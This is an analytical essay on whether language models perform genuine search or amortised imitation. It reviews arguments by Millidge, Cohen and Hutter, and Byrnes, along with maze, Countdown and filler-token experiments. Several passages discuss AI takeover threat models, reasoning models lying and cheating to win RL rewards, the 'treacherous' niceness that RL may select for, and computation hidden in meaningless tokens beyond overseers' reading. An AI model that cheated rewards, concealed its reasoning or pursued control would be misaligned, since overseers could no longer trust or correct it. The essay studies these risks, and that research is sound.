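### Solving each case or learning one mapping

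Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, took the terms "direct" and "amortized" from statistics and used them to turn this suspicion into an argument. A direct optimizer receives a problem x and looks through the available answers A for the best one:

answer(x) = the y in A that minimizes L(x, y)

L is the loss, which is lower for better answers. All the computation happens after the problem is given. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible continuations from the current board position.

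An amortized optimizer starts from a dataset D of problems paired with solutions. Training adjusts the settings φ of a function f until its outputs match those solutions as closely as possible on average:

φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of ℓ(y, f<sub>φ</sub>(x)) over the pairs (x, y) in D

answer(x) = f<sub>φ*</sub>(x)

The training is expensive, but each answer afterwards is cheap, so the cost spreads over many uses. (Millidge wrote his formulas for estimating probability distributions. A commenter who found slips in them proposed the more general form on which these are based.)

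L depends on how good an answer is, while ℓ depends only on how far the output is from the recorded solution, even if that solution was bad. The difference is clearest with unlimited computing power, when a direct optimizer finds the best answer and an amortized optimizer finds the best possible estimate of which answers the data would contain.

Suppose a dataset of chess games between club players includes a position where 60% of them castle and 2% find a winning sacrifice. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer plays the sacrifice every time. A perfect amortized optimizer, which picks each move as often as the players did, castles 60% of the time and plays the sacrifice 2% of the time. More computing power helps an amortized optimizer match these percentages more closely, but it doesn't improve the play.

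Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things that look nothing like its past behavior, limited mainly by the exponential growth of the tree of possibilities. An amortized system depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and he thinks current neural networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far beyond their training data. He expects extra data and computing power to bring sharply diminishing returns, as they have in language modeling generally. Amortized systems should therefore stay close to their past behavior, and sudden jumps in ability should be much less likely. He also argues that if the data makes dangerous outputs improbable, a better model will produce fewer of them, and the main risk is that the model generalizes wrongly.

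Millidge's best example is a proposal to ask a future GPT for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how researchers solved the alignment problem. The training data contains no such book, but it does contain plenty of present-day speculation about the solution, so a more accurate model would imitate that speculation more accurately. He allows for one odd exception, a model strong enough to work out the solution but not yet good enough at prediction to rule out the solution appearing in its data.

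The argument is convincing for a system that copies a fixed set of human solutions, but less convincing for amortized optimization in general, as commenters on the post pointed out. One observed that almost anything can be described as modeling a distribution. A system that perfectly copied a dataset of a superintelligent system's decisions would be superintelligent too. Another noted that in reinforcement learning, developers use extra computing power largely to generate new experience, so unlimited computing power would produce an unlimited dataset, including solutions that no human ever wrote. If a strong chess program had supplied the games in the example above, the amortized optimizer would play the sacrifice nearly every time. The limit therefore depends on the source of the solutions and how well the network generalizes.

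### Searches built from imitated moves

Millidge accepts that real systems can combine both types of optimization. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, ran a tree search guided by two learned functions, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated how good a position was without playing it out. Millidge thinks the most likely form of advanced AI is a hybrid that relies mostly on amortized optimization. He also sees people as hybrids, who do familiar tasks automatically but can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

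He also makes two concessions that matter more now that reasoning models exist than they did in 2022. In a footnote, he says that prompting a language model to write a chain of thought can be seen as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". In a postscript on whether an amortized system could come to contain a direct optimizer, he distinguishes two places where one might form.

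Millidge thinks a powerful optimizer is unlikely to form inside a single pass through the network, because a pass has a fixed length and current networks have no good way to branch, as a tree search must. One commenter thought this was too confident, since nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs. An optimizer could also form across many passes, linked by the tokens they write. In ordinary text generation, Millidge thinks, it would probably have to hide information for later passes in the wording of the text, which would be hard to learn. But he adds that passing information along is almost the entire purpose of giving a model a scratchpad.

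A chain of thought is a scratchpad, so the second concession applies to every reasoning model. Millidge concludes that amortized systems stay near their past behavior. Even if this holds for each forward pass, it may fail over ten thousand passes in a row if the model uses them to compare options.

The chess example shows how much it can help to compare candidate moves. If someone samples 100 moves from the amortized optimizer that finds the winning sacrifice 2% of the time, the chance that the sacrifice is among them is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. If a judge can then pick the best move, the combined system plays the sacrifice in most such positions, although it contains only the judge and a copy of club players. Another of Millidge's commenters described the same arrangement for language models. With a model that scores outputs, a developer can generate many answers to each question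 and keep the best, which is direct optimization, or train the language model against the scores until it produces such answers on the first attempt, which is amortized optimization.

The part of a system that judges options can also be outside the network. Commenters mentioned programs such as AutoGPT, which run a language model in a loop. One worried about a planner that would use a language model to generate a few sensible options and predict their likely outcomes, then choose among them. Such a planner wouldn't have to search through thousands of tiny movements, where direct optimization usually gets stuck in the real world.

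### Why a good imitator might not take over

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reach a conclusion like Millidge's with a shorter argument. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human because it would be easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner imitates humans well, and the better it does so, the less likely it is to cause human extinction.

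They then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over the whole for its own ends. The "rational subroutine" argument, which they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the closest to the question of imitated search. According to this argument, a system that imitates people working out how to achieve a goal must contain a component capable of means-end reasoning, which is reasoning from a goal to the actions that would bring it about. That component would discover that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to gain control over humans, and would set about doing so.

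Cohen and Hutter first reply that "means-end reasoning" covers two very different kinds of reasoning. Humans reason fairly well but a bit lazily, and stop when a plan seems good enough. An unlimited reasoner would use every resource within reach to make success slightly more certain. They argue that predicting human behavior requires only the human kind, and that anyone who thinks the unlimited kind would help has to explain how.

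Their second reply is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning component takes a goal, the available actions and a model of how those actions affect the world, and it returns a list of actions. Suppose it plans how to get computers manufactured by typing on a keyboard connected to email and a bank account. It returns the right keystrokes, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. Inside an imitator, the list is a set of values in memory that help predict what a person would type next. Computing the plan would also carry it out only if the available actions were writing those values into memory, which imitating a human planner never requires.

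In the first reply, Cohen and Hutter concede that an imitator might contain a planner, but they deny that the planner would be much stronger than a human one. They could therefore agree with the functionalists that a simulated planner really plans, and the dispute would then be about how strong the planner is.

An imitator might accidentally become a stronger optimizer than the people it imitates. Another of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter take from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the first. They answer that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. Even the most careful human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to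 make sure the paper is good. The learner also has to explain all its data, and a theory that people act like people in most situations but optimize perfectly in a few would be needlessly complicated.

This is a good answer about extinction, but an imitator could still do serious harm short of that. Humans have written computer worms that did enormous damage, and an excellent imitation of the right human could do the same. Also, nobody has ever been in a position to take total control, so history provides little evidence of what people would do if they could.

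### When software runs the text

Cohen and Hutter's second reply assumes a gap between writing a plan and carrying it out. For a chatbot, that is roughly true. If the model writes the emails that would order the computers, a person reads them and decides whether to send them. In an AI agent, software runs the model's text as commands and returns the results to the model, which then writes the next command. The agent sends the emails itself, and it doesn't have to escape any restrictions to do so, because someone deliberately connected its output to the email account.

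The reply is still partly right. The software runs only what the model writes, so a plan formed by some component inside the network has no effect unless the model writes it out. If the model is a pure imitator, it writes what a person would have written in that situation. But a model could write a harmful plan openly, either because a user asks for one or because it is imitating someone who wants to do harm.

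Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar case in responding to the writer Gwern Branwen, who imagined a model that comes to believe it is the superintelligence in a story and acts accordingly. They reply that a human novelist doesn't know how to take over the world. If you wrote such a story, the takeover would fail even if your character's actions were sent directly to a computer on the internet, and it would fail in the same way for a system that imitated you.

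When the output is connected, all the protection comes from the limits of human ability. Those limits rule out a plan for conquering the world, but not one for breaking into a poorly defended company, which people do regularly. An agent that imitates a skilled intruder can do the same, and its operator can run many copies at once. Cohen and Hutter's argument was not meant to cover this, and it offers little reassurance about an AI that does great harm without ending humanity.

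They also say the argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider those agents dangerous and want regulators to treat imitators separately. Reasoning models don't fit neatly into either category, because developers train them with both imitation and reinforcement learning. How far the argument applies to them depends on which kind of training their ability comes from.

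### Counting the bits

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who mainly studies how to make future brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the skill in language models' outputs comes almost entirely from imitation. He asks why a model produces a particular output when that output is part of a skillful plan. Chance can't explain it, because random outputs almost never add up to anything skillful. For language models, he says, the explanation is 99% that a human would have written the same thing in similar circumstances.

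To show where the 99% comes from, he imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guesses how likely the model is to get it right after each stage of training. He says the numbers are more or less made up. The gain from each stage, in bits of optimization power, is log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
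|---|---|---|
| None (random settings) | 10<sup>−50</sup> | – |
| Pretraining on text | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, which is 95%, not 99%. The gap isn't important, because the percentage depends mostly on the starting figure. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of producing one particular string of just under 11 tokens. A difficult proof is far longer, so a realistic starting figure would probably be much lower, even though a proof can take many forms. With a starting chance of about 10<sup>−248</sup> and the later figures unchanged, pretraining's share would be 99%.

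For the same reason, the percentage is a poor guide to what later training achieves. Most of those 156 bits go into things like writing words instead of gibberish and using mathematical notation correctly. The last 8 bits raise the chance of a correct proof from 0.1% to 30%, which cuts the average number of attempts a user needs from 1,000 to three or four.

The difference becomes much larger when a task has several hard steps. Suppose a task requires five such proofs in a row, with one attempt at each, and the attempts are independent. The pretrained model succeeds once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries, and the fully trained model about once in 400. Later training still accounts for only 5% of the bits, but it has turned a practically impossible task into one that an operator could finish in an afternoon by retrying it.

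Byrnes uses the numbers to support a claim about where the behavior comes from, not about how useful later training is. He thinks that reinforcement learning mostly makes some patterns from pretraining more common than others and rarely builds new ones. He says developers design training on human feedback to keep the model close to its pretrained state. As he understands it, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few changes to the model. He also says that enough reinforcement learning could change this. When he repeated the claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a commenter objected that reinforcement learning now made up a growing part of training and that the papers he relied on might already be out of date.

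### Habits that come with the ability

Byrnes argues that the source of a model's ability matters because it affects what else the model picks up. During pretraining, observations turn directly into behavior, so a model that observes Ahmed standing in line for ice cream learns to do the same. A person who sees Ahmed learns that there is ice cream and that the line takes a few minutes, but will join the line only if they want ice cream or want to be like Ahmed.

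As a result, Byrnes argues, human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", since they underlie the behavior that the model copies. People who help a friend set up a business don't usually cheat the friend as soon as it becomes profitable, and text by and about such people doesn't usually end that way either. (Yudkowsky objects that these models are predictors and not imitators, which Byrnes thinks overlooks how directly their predictions become actions.)

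Millidge argues that an imitator can't reach results far from its data. Byrnes makes the separate claim that an imitator will tend to pursue the results it can reach in ordinary human ways, without treating everyone else as an obstacle. Either claim could be true without the other, since a model might have human scruples and superhuman ability, or ordinary ability and no scruples.

Byrnes himself notes exceptions. Models don't always generalize as humans would, and he mentions the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023. Much of what they train on is also fiction or raw data, so copying it isn't quite the same as copying human behavior.

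### Shallow and deep imitation

In the 2026 essay, Byrnes says an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways: imitation and what he calls consequentialism, which means wanting something to happen and searching for actions that bring it about. He expects AI systems that work the second way to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He thinks language models will never get far beyond human knowledge as long as imitation is their main source of ability.

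A commenter replied that the argument seemed to consider only shallow imitation. Humans invented writing, so a perfect imitation of the humans who lived before writing would invent it too. A system that copied people deeply enough would copy their ability to go beyond what they had learned.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern industry without outside help, and Byrnes thinks that language models as he knew them in early 2026 could not do anything comparable. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they trained themselves on whatever seemed right, they would learn their own mistakes and build on them until the process failed. A reliable method would have to select ideas by whether they worked, and over the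 centuries its influence on the models would replace that of the human text they were trained on.

Byrnes's claim is about learning over time. He says that a model clearly draws on deep and wide understanding, not shallow imitation, while it answers a question. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the change between the two well enough to learn a subject that nobody has written about. Byrnes compares this to trying to learn by imitation how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved by playing against itself. A model could copy AlphaZero's moves at each stage of training, but it wouldn't learn from the games alone how to keep improving after the record ended.

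The commenter wasn't fully satisfied, objecting that if language models lack something humans have, they are imperfect imitators, which isn't evidence against imitation itself. The commenter also wondered whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thought they couldn't. If none of them had ever seen linear algebra, he said, each would need far more than an hour to get comfortable with the others' notes on bases, determinants and eigenvectors, so none would ever add to them. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he grants that someone might build a system that keeps training a language model on new data, but if it worked, he would credit the code that runs the training, not imitation.

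Byrnes's case is stronger for the long run than for the short run. Inventing linear algebra from nothing takes a great deal of accumulated learning, so a system that couldn't retain what it learned would struggle. But many harmful tasks only require combining existing knowledge in a clever way, and a model may be able to do that in a few hours with everything relevant in its notes. His remark about deep understanding is compatible with this. Someone who doubts that language models could populate the sealed box can still worry about the harm one might do in the short run.

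### Training that selects for success

Byrnes does not find this reassuring in the long term. He says that either language models will stay dependent on imitation and some other kind of AI will eventually overtake them, or developers will find a way to end that dependence and the models will lose their human habits too.

*Foom & Doom 2* describes how this might happen, using pie charts that Byrnes calls oversimplified. After pretraining, some of a model's behavior is nice and stays nice when circumstances change. A little is treacherous, meaning it is nice only until the model could gain by betrayal. The rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behavior, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same to the person giving feedback. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds.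 Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, since lying and cheating are often effective.

His evidence for the last step is thin. He cites frequent users who reported that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, but he acknowledges that some early training tasks contained bugs that let models succeed by cheating. Developers can fix such bugs. He doesn't know whether developers can make models more competent without making them behave worse. One commenter on his later essay thought they probably could, by continuing to train the model's character alongside its skills, but was less sure about superintelligent systems.

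A theorem gives the worry some support. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a model, they often penalize it for moving too far from the original imitator. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence the new model's outputs give that the imitator didn't write them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty can be surprisingly weak if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. Such an imitator considers every computable theory of the people it imitates and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs.

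The proof takes any such theory and adds a twist. Until some event E happens for the first time, people behave as the original theory predicts. After that, they search for the policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The program for the twisted theory is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward goal, s is a number that tells the search how high to aim, and d is a small constant for the code of the search itself. Because E has never happened, no past observation can count against the twist, so the twisted theory keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the original theory's weight. Switching to the reward-maximizing policy after E therefore costs at most Δ bits of divergence in total, no matter how long the system runs afterwards.

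If Δ is 100, an imitator alone might make the switch only about once in 10<sup>30</sup> runs. But a system that reinforcement learning has pushed toward reward, with an allowance of 100 bits, could make it every time. Over an output of 10,000 tokens, that allowance averages a hundredth of a bit per token. More training data hardly helps, because new situations that are simple to describe keep turning up. A search procedure is so short to write down that an ideal imitator can't rule out strong search in these situations.

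Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the open model Mixtral and found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviors. A system they trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from Mixtral, exploited this. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether earning nearly the highest reward counts as simple in practice. Still, the theorem shows that Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitators can fail once training adds a reward, even if a penalty keeps the model close to the imitator.

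A commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and models still weren't ruthless. He said it depended on what "dominate" meant, since a lot of computing power can go into reinforcement learning without diluting what pretraining taught. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining and got a model that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning had made a model's chain of thought unreadable in any language and the model still behaved well. He might be confused if trained models regularly produced results that the pretrained model had only a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of producing, however cleverly one sampled from it. That would mean later training had supplied more than 300 bits, compared with 8 in his example of the proof.

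## Models trained to copy the records of a search algorithm

Researchers have trained language models on the records of search algorithms to find out whether the models learn to search or only to write as if they were searching. A search algorithm leaves a complete record of the options it considered, and a short program can check a copy of that record line by line. Human text is harder to use for this because when someone writes "that fails, so I'll try something else", nobody can check what the writer tried, let alone whether a model that copies the sentence has tried anything.

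### A* search

Most of these experiments use A* (pronounced "A star"), a 1968 method for finding shortest paths. In a maze, A* keeps an *open list* of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from, and a *closed list* of cells that it has finished with. It scores each open cell by adding two numbers:

f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h estimates the number of steps left to the goal. In a grid, the usual estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. At every turn, A* moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

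Suppose the goal is two rows above the start and one column to the right. The cell above the start scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the cell below it scores 1 + 4 = 5, so A* explores the cell above first. Each further step toward the goal leaves the score unchanged, and each step away adds 2. If walls force a path away from the goal, its score rises, and once another cell on the open list has a lower score, A* continues from that cell instead. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* finds a shortest path.

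A* counts as search under any definition in this debate. A* traces usually list g and h on every line, so they include the evaluations that Gandhi and colleagues left out of their traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, so they knew everything in the models' training data. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a 30-by-30 maze, an A* trace and a path to the goal. They trained some models on mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops.

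The researchers also trained models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different one. These *swapped* traces have the right format but record a search of the wrong maze from the wrong starting point. If traces help because they teach a model to run A*, swapping them should remove the benefit.

A program checked each trace by replaying it while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejected the trace at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was not on the open list. It also rejected traces that never closed the goal, and traces whose path differed from the one the model then gave. The researchers' list of errors does not include closing a cell while a better-scoring one is open, so a valid trace is good evidence that the model tracked the state of the search, but weaker evidence that the scores decided which cell it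 closed next.

For each kind of maze, the table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which the model produced a legal path to the goal, whether or not it was the shortest. The first three kinds have no loops. The drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves, with open chambers and looping corridors.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
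|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on traces helped greatly, even when the traces came from the wrong maze. The swapped models did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes and much better on the caves and random walls, although none of the traces they wrote was valid. When the researchers retrained the random-wall models from a different random start, the ranking was the same.

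The models trained on correct traces usually wrote a valid trace when they found a correct path. On familiar mazes, 98% of the Wilson model's correct paths and 81% of the random-wall model's came after a valid trace, and the rest came after an invalid one. In about 8% of the Wilson model's responses, the trace was legal but the path that came after it didn't match.

Other tests suggest that these models had not learned A* itself. In one, a model was trained on mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it found a path 68% of the time, and 88% of those answers had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures fell to 16% and 52%. Longer traces have more chances for error, but if errors were equally likely at every token, about 78% of the longer traces should still have been valid. In another test, a model trained on Wilson mazes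 was given 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost immediately. The model solved five, and in many cases kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, models trained on a mix of the two kinds of trace solved fewer Wilson mazes than models trained on either kind alone. They solved 60% to 65% when a quarter to three-quarters of their traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A likely reason is that a model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content, while a model trained on a mixture has to learn when to rely on them.

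### Better answers and worse traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 new mazes with a group-based reinforcement learning method common for reasoning models. Accuracy rose in nearly every case, but the traces did not reliably improve. The random-wall model trained on correct traces went from solving 56% of familiar mazes to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson model trained on correct traces rose from 80% to 90% accuracy, and its trace validity stayed at 97% to 98%. The swapped models reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on random-wall mazes, but still produced no valid traces.

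This would be expected from training that rewards only the answer. But the fall in validity doesn't prove that the random-wall model was searching less. The most common new error was closing a cell that the trace had never added to the open list. The checker would reject such a trace whether the model was choosing cells at random or skipping lines it no longer needed, as people do when they get better at long division.

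### The argument against calling it reasoning

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at Arizona State University, argues that researchers should call such text "intermediate tokens", a neutral term, rather than reasoning or thinking. Besides the maze results, it cites the group's question-answering experiments, in which pretrained models that learned from incorrect traces outperformed models that learned from correct ones. It also warns that readable traces mislead people. In another of the group's studies, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept wrong answers. The paper recommends checking the answer itself rather than relying on the trace.

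They offer a different explanation of why the text helps, which they describe as speculative. For any task, some extra text may make the model more likely to solve it, and training teaches the model to produce that text. The text doesn't have to make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares producing this text to mumbling to jog one's memory, and suggests that the models mostly do "approximate retrieval" from what they learned in training.

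Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that users can't rely on a trace to mean what it appears to mean, and they accept that it may sometimes do so. They leave open how the tokens help the model, and they exclude commands to outside tools, which must mean something to work. Their position is compatible with a model that searches somewhere other than in its text.

One argument from Kambhampati and colleagues is weak. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. They reply that the only difference in the model after the "aha" is that it has one more token to read. That is true, but a model also only gains more text to read when it writes "leaving 1, 4 and 7" in the number puzzle, and later passes can make good use of that text.

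A model that solves 95% of mazes of an unfamiliar kind can't be recalling stored paths, so it must work them out as it goes. It might not compare routes to do this, because one can solve a loop-free maze by blocking off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only one corridor remains. The swapped models might use a method like this, or they might explore several routes at once inside their layers. We can't tell which from their text, because it describes a different maze.

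### How meaningless text can help

An experiment with rows of dots shows one way that irrelevant text could help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model has to determine whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three work, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

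A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples. A model that could write a row of dots before answering scored 100%, while one that had to answer at once scored 66%, close to guessing.

The dots have no meaning, but the model still runs a full pass through its layers at each one and can store results in its activations there. Pfau and colleagues describe how this could solve the puzzle. At each dot, the model would add one pair of strings, and in the next layer it would look for a third string that brings the sum to zero. To answer, it would check for a match at any of the dots. To test whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze most of the model and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy improved as more dots became available.

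Testing every pair and answering according to the result is a crude but genuine search, and a reader would see only punctuation.

Written working can carry a result from one pass to the next, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries nothing back to the bottom layer. More dots can widen a search by letting the model examine more options in parallel, but they can't deepen it, because the number of layers still limits how many steps can depend on one another. In complexity theory terms, a model with dots can solve only highly parallel problems.

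The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, no better than when it answered immediately. It succeeded only when half of its training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs, which it could then learn to compute without writing them out. Examples of more human-like working, where each step depended on the last, didn't help it use the dots.

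Swapped maze traces plausibly work the same way, but nobody has shown that they do. A model that writes a long trace about another maze gets thousands of extra forward passes before giving a path. It can also do some of the computation while writing the path, since each step is a token that later passes can use.

Together, the two experiments show that the text a model writes isn't enough to tell whether it is searching. A model that writes an invalid or meaningless trace may still be searching in its activations, and a model that writes a valid trace may not have used it to find the answer, since models trained on the same mazes did as well or better with irrelevant traces. But this result doesn't show that models trained on correct traces ignore them. Using irrelevant traces wouldn't help a model predict the path, whereas a model trained on correct ones might depend on them heavily. Testing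 this would require changing a trace partway through and checking how the path changes, if at all.

### When the answer is inside the trace

In the maze experiments, the path came after the trace, so a model could ignore the trace and still get the path right. In the version of the number game Countdown that Gandhi and colleagues set up in 2024, the solution had to appear in the trace itself, so a trace about another puzzle would be useless.

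Countdown works like the 24 puzzle, but the target varies, in this case from 10 to 100. Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with their 12 strategies, and only 57% reached the target. They trained one model on these searches, including the failures, and another on only the correct solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. The first model solved about 51% of puzzles with new combinations of numbers, and the second solved only 25.7%. Training on mistakes and recoveries therefore helped more than training on nearly twice as many correct solutions.

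Some of that advantage came from having more attempts. The first model could write out many branches, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was a solution, so even random choices would sometimes have succeeded. But the model's choices followed a pattern, and the states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first strategy (one that follows a branch down before trying the next) that preferred numbers whose sum was close to the target. Those preferences never appeared in the text, so the model seems to have learned some of the evaluation from its effects on the search.

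The researchers then trained the model further, either on its own correct solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short ones. This raised the share of new puzzles it solved by 5 or 6 percentage points. In the paper's best-known result, the improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles that had gone unsolved when the researchers generated the data. Some other strategy might have solved many of those puzzles. In a stricter test, the models solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

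The models outperformed the search algorithms whose records they copied, but only slightly, and those algorithms were weak. Some of these algorithms kept only the best few branches at each step, whereas a program that tried every path would need at most 1,152 attempts per puzzle and would find every solution. The reported successes also came after training that rewarded correct answers, so they don't show what imitation could have done alone.

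*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of the puzzle, with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999. The traces came from a modified A* search guided by tricks that human players use. In one trace, the search starts from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, with a target of 425. It multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, goes back, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75. A model with only 3 million parameters solved 71% of puzzles with targets it had never trained on. In about 95% of its moves, it correctly recorded which numbers were left.

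The paper explicitly does not assume that the model runs A* internally or stores alternative states. But the researchers did check whether the model's activations contained information a searcher would need, namely whether the target was still reachable without backtracking. Simple classifiers could read this from the activations to a substantial degree, and could also predict whether the final answer would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions of correctness reached about 0.94 by the end of a trace, though by then the model has often already written the solution.

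They then pushed the activations toward "correct" to see whether the model would search better, but it didn't. In the best cases from one set of trials, the push fixed 5 answers out of 256 and spoiled 3 or 4 others. The model therefore contains something like an evaluation, but nobody has shown that the evaluation decides what the model does next, which pruning requires. The failed pushes don't rule that out, because the model could use the information in a more complicated form than a single direction, as the researchers suggest.

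Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, applied A\* to logical proofs written in ordinary English. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was valid. Before training, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters produced almost no correct proofs. After training on A\* traces and then reinforcement learning, the larger one scored 93.5% on a standard set of problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that had only seen examples in its prompt, scored 79.6%. When the trained models succeeded, they took about as few unnecessary steps as A\* itself.

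That is strong evidence that small models can learn to write correct and efficient searches. It is weaker evidence of how they do it, since the researchers scored only the output. They also found that on problems with many branches, models that copied A* with a perfect estimate of the remaining distance solved fewer than models that copied a search with no estimate. A perfect estimate leads almost straight to the proof, so the trace shows the right choices but not how to make them.

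Theoretical work has begun to explain how much of this a network can do without writing anything down. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out search algorithms with the right settings. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary training can find such settings, given suitably chosen traces. In its construction, a network with k layers can look 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight. Training without traces may produce much more limited search. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small networks that had to plan without writing anything down learned to plan three steps ahead but failed quickly when the plans got longer or had more branches.

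### From small models to large ones

The most surprising maze result, that irrelevant traces can beat relevant ones, did not carry over when Valmeekam and colleagues used a pretrained model. They took Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a huge amount of text, and trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. On new Wilson mazes, it scored at least 98% whether the traces were correct, swapped or absent. On the depth-first mazes, it solved 99% with correct traces, 77% with swapped traces and 78% with none. On the drunkard's-walk caves, swapped traces gave the lowest score of the three, 38%.

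The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, and the model with swapped traces did do far better than Qwen3-8B before the extra training. But its only advantage over the model trained without traces was on random walls, where both solved less than 1%. For this model the content of the trace mattered, at least on one unfamiliar kind of maze. The researchers note that Qwen might already have seen maze problems, which would explain why it needed so little help.

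In 2023, researchers found that adding dots between the question and the answer did not help large commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that newer models do benefit, without any special training. On small systems of equations, the dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. They also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers kept it from reasoning in words.

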